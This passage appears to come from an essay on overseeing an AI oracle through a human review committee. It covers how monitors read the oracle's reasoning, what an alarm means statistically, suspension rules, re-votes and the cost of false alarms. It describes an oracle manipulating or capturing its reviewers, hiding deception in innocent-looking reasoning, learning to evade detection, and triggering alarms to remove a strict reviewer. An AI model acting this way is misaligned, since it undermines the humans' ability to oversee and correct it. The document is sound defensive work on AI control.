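| How often a manipulative oracle's reasoning looks suspicious | Chance of manipulation if the monitors find something suspicious | Chance of manipulation if they find nothing |
|---|---|---|
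| 60% | 76% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 34% | 4.6% |

Finding no sign of manipulation in the oracle's reasoning lowers the monitors' suspicion by more than half if manipulation usually shows there, but only slightly if it rarely does. Reasoning that looks innocent can also mislead, as it did in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

The reviewers themselves should not read the reasoning, because it gives the oracle another way to persuade them. Developers should also avoid penalising suspicious passages in training, because that might remove the passages without removing the manipulation. Similarly, vetoing the worst conversations in the same experiment left subtler deception.

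### What an alarm means

Most committees will probably not be captured in any given quarter, so many alarms will be false. Imagine 2,000 committees, of which 100 have been captured. If monitoring detects 80 per cent of captures and raises false alarms for 5 per cent of the other 1,900 committees, it produces 80 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A committee that triggers an alarm therefore has about a 46 per cent chance of having been captured.

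This figure depends heavily on the assumed share of committees that are captured, which nobody can yet base on experience. If 1 per cent were captured, an alarm would mean a 14 per cent chance of capture, compared with 80 per cent if 20 per cent were captured. The assumed detection rate is also optimistic unless the change is large, because a committee sees so few planted questions.

A second alarm from an independent test would raise the 46 per cent to 93 per cent. But two charts that use the same ten planted questions are not independent, because one badly written question could distort both. A suspicious chart combined with a suspicious result from the test with different readers would be more convincing, because the chart measures the reviewers and the test measures the oracle.

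### Who decides, and what they suspend

The committee should not judge its own alarm, because reviewers who trust the oracle too much would probably also trust it to be harmless. The outside body should decide, without consulting the oracle. Since the oracle's successes may have impressed that body too, the charter should make the first steps automatic:

- The operators put no new questions to the oracle for four weeks and hold back any answers that nobody has read.
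- The outside body freezes appointments and rule changes.
- The monitors preserve the votes, ratings, answers and reasoning.
- The reviewers stop voting but keep their pay, and nobody publishes their names.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends both scheduled reviews and reviews after an incident or sudden change. In its medical example, problems are judged by their scale, persistence and effect on patients. The outside body could use similar criteria to decide whether to narrow the suspension. It might soon allow a different panel to resume work on other subjects if only one reviewer's ratings of drug questions have changed, but it should keep everything on hold if all nine reviewers' ratings have changed.

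During the four weeks, the monitors should check their own work as carefully as the committee's. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* likewise investigates both sides when human and automated grades diverge, without assuming which is at fault. In Houston, every unexpected result in the early secret tests came from a mistake in preparing the test. Once, an analyst found methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, because the quality division had contaminated it.

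### Voting again on past approvals

If the alarm survives these checks, a new panel should vote on the questions the committee approved during the suspect period. The outside body can draw the panel by lot from people who have not read the answers. Panel members should see only what the original reviewers knew about each question, not the earlier verdict.

The new panel will reverse some approvals even if the committee was never captured. An independent panel of nine would refuse a borderline question 75 per cent of the time, whatever the first panel decided. The monitors therefore need to know how many reversals to expect without any influence. They can estimate this from the first quarter's approvals if the committee voted on all forty questions before it heard any answers.

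For example, the panel might receive 24 approvals from the first quarter and 24 from the suspect quarter in random order. If it refused 6 of the first group and 14 of the second, the difference would support the alarm, since chance would produce a gap that large only about 4 per cent of the time. But the suspect questions might have been harder, so the panel should also rate each decision's difficulty. It should also vote again on some past refusals, in case the oracle had gained by blocking questions.

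Reversing an approval doesn't undo the release of the answer, so the outside body has to find out who received each answer whose approval the panel reverses and what they have done with it. For example, it might halt a field trial of a new wheat variety while specialists check the answer the trial relies on. It should begin with uses that could do serious and irreversible harm, even if the evidence of capture is stronger for other approvals.

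If the panel's results and the other evidence point to capture, the outside body should replace the panel and restore the rules that applied before the drift began. It can restore them quickly if someone has kept a copy. The developers of the automated judge with the weekly check keep old versions of its grading instructions, and a person must approve any new version before they use it. The oracle should stay suspended until its developers can explain what happened. They should not simply train it until the alarms stop, since that could teach it to avoid detection.

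### The price of a false alarm

With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each quarter, a committee that was never captured would have one about every five years. If each one stopped the oracle for a whole quarter, people would lose one answer in twenty or wait longer for it. This might do little harm in crop research but serious harm if doctors needed the answers during an epidemic.

At a 46 per cent chance of capture, a suspension is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is at least 1.2 times the harm done by stopping needlessly. A four-week pause easily meets that standard if the committee handles questions about pathogens. Removing reviewers permanently or scrapping the oracle should require stronger evidence, because either would do much more harm if the alarm were false.

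False alarms also harm the reviewers. Colleagues may stop trusting a careful reviewer's judgment, and other people may decline to serve. After several false alarms, the outside body may start to ignore alarms.

If an alarm led to a reviewer's permanent removal, an oracle could get rid of its strictest critic by writing answers that made her ratings swing enough to trigger one. The charter should let her return after the investigation unless it finds evidence against her beyond the change in her ratings. Her temporary replacement should be drawn by lot from the existing pool, so that nobody can use the alarm to choose a friendlier reviewer.
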